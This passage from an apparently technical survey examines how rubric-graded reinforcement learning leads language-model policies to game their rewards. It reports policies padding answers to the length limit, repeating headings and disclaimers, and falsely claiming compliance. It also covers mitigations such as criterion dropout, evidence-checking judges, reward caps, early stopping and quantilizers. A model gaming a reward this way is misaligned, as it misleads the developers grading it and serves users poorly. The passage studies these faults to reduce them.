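Suppose one answer leads its group by 1 because of a single criterion with $w\delta=1$, and another leads by 1 because of ten criteria with $w\delta=0.1$ each. At $f=0.5$, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second, so an answer that depends on one trick gets a much less reliable reward.

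Near-duplicate criteria weaken this protection. If three criteria all ask for clear organisation, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, which improved the results further in both fields and at every model size.

However, dropout doesn't penalise surplus material. Before normalisation, it shrinks the average advantage of every answer by the same factor, so an addition that sometimes meets a criterion still raises an answer's advantage on average, and one that meets none still carries no penalty. Late in training, every science answer from the policy trained without dropout ran to the length limit, often with repeated headings and placeholder lists. The policies trained with dropout produced more varied outputs, which suggests they relied less on templates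 but doesn't show that their answers were shorter.

### Judges that need evidence

Some judges must find the required content in an answer before they give credit for it. When researchers regraded the answers that claimed compliance under this rule, most of the undeserved credit disappeared. *MetaRubric* builds a similar check into training. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion's credit is the lowest of the three scores, so a high score for satisfying the criterion can't make up for missing content.

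The method also multiplies the total by $(1+Q)/2$, where $Q$ is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision. The penalty for padding is fairly mild, because an answer with a $Q$ of 0 keeps half of its reward. A concise answer that covers 40% of the rubric with a $Q$ of 1 gets 0.40, while a padded one that covers 90% with a $Q$ of 0 gets 0.45.

Without MetaRubric's evidence checks, a four-billion-parameter model scored 1.22 points below the full method's 13.02 on the hardest HealthBench conversations. On a test of dental images, a related model scored 2.59 points below the full method's 26.35. Each version was trained only once, so chance could account for part of these differences. MetaRubric also rewrites the criteria between stages of training. Training a new policy from the start on the final criteria recovered only 5% of the HealthBench improvement, so a developer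 can't skip the revisions by copying the finished criteria.

When a criterion is countable, programs can supply the evidence, as in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, where the resulting policies hardly ever claimed to have met the criteria. The judge's score there also puts firm requirements first, so an answer that meets even one more of them ranks higher, however well the other answer does on matters of degree such as vivid language. The drawback was a smaller gain, or none, on general requests. On Arena-Hard, the two policies scored 52.5 and 56.0, compared with 52.9 before training and 62.0 for the policy that had learned to assess itself.

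*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* restricts the judge further. For some criteria, the judge only copies a value out of the answer, and a separate tool checks whether it is correct. A claim of success in the answer can then affect the grade on those criteria only by confusing the judge about which value to copy.

In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), which trains agents to edit video, the judge must cite records of what the agent did and abstain if they are inadequate. The researchers warn that checking these citations neither proves that a verdict is right nor eliminates reward hacking. They also deliberately kept their rule against repetition narrow. It applies only when an agent runs the same command and gets matching output three turns in a row, and there is evidence that the work was redundant.

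Requiring evidence that an answer meets a criterion removes the reward for text that earned credit by mistake, such as a claim of compliance. Its main limit as a way to reduce overshooting is that it doesn't discourage accurate repetition, because the third copy of a disclaimer is still good evidence that the answer contains one. Discouraging repetition requires a penalty.

### Stopping at enough

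A reward that levels off does not necessarily stop the policy from adding text. Pass/fail grading already caps the reward for each answer, but the average reward keeps rising as long as extra text makes failure less likely.

Lowering the score needed for full marks makes the pressure to overshoot fade sooner but doesn't remove it. Suppose a rubric has 25 equal criteria and any answer that meets at least 20 gets full marks. A policy that meets each criterion independently 80% of the time averages 20, but only 62% of its answers get full marks. That share rises to 97% if the policy meets each criterion 90% of the time, and to 99.9% if it meets each one 95% of the time. Training would therefore keep pushing the policy well past the level the developer considered enough. The drawback of a lower cap is that an answer could get full marks while missing the most important criterion.

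A cap works better with a penalty for each warning. The penalty makes the policy stop adding warnings once the penalty for another one would exceed what that warning adds to the average reward.

Developers could also limit the pass rate by no longer updating on a prompt once, say, 90% of its answers pass. In the earlier random model of word counts, a policy with a 90% pass rate uses the required word eight times on average, compared with twelve at 99%. With this smaller margin, however, one answer in ten breaks the rule.

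Early stopping ends the run before the policy gets worse. In Yang and colleagues' medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score peaked at about step 240 and then declined. The checkpoint from that step would have scored nearly the same as the best dropout run. Finding the peak required a judge that costs at least twenty times as much per token as the training judge. The gap Mahmoud and colleagues measured between answers written with and without the rubric might be a cheaper signal of when to stop.

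Early stopping helps only if the improvement comes before the harm. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the loss in appropriateness came so early that a developer could have avoided it only by stopping almost immediately and giving up most of the learning. The strong KL penalty in the same experiment involved much the same trade-off.

Quantilizers limit from the start how strongly an agent selects for its goal. A quantilizer takes a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks the actions by how well they achieve the goal, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that they respond to the danger that an agent maximising a goal will ignore whatever its designers left out. For example, a trading system might make money without regard to whether it crashes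 the market.

For a language model, the ordinary actions could be the untrained model's answers. Picking from the top tenth makes any answer at most ten times as likely as before. If one in a million of the untrained model's answers is a loop of keywords, at most one in 100,000 of the selected answers will be. In general, if selection keeps the top fraction $q$ of answers, the average of any harm that can't be negative is at most $1/q$ times what it was before.

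The guarantee limits rare disasters well but does little to prevent common, mild faults. If untrained answers contain one unnecessary disclaimer on average, the bound for $q=0.1$ allows an average of ten. A quantilizer limits the strength of selection but doesn't change the goal, so if the goal is coverage, it will still favour longer answers.

If the checker is exact, picking a passing answer at random avoids most of the surplus. In the earlier example of a model that averages five uses of "interview", the picked answers would average 6.6 uses, about half as many as training might produce. Since 56% of that model's answers pass, it has to write fewer than two answers, on average, for each one it keeps. If only one in a thousand passed, it would have to write about a thousand.

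Choosing the best of several answers offers similar protection, because with sixteen answers, no answer can become more than sixteen times as likely. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the judge picked the best of sixteen answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The chosen answers averaged 85.1 on IFEval's four measures, compared with about 81 for the policies trained using GRPO and the same judge. The untrained model can match a trained policy this way without learning new habits, but it has to write sixteen answers for every question, and the judge has to grade them all.
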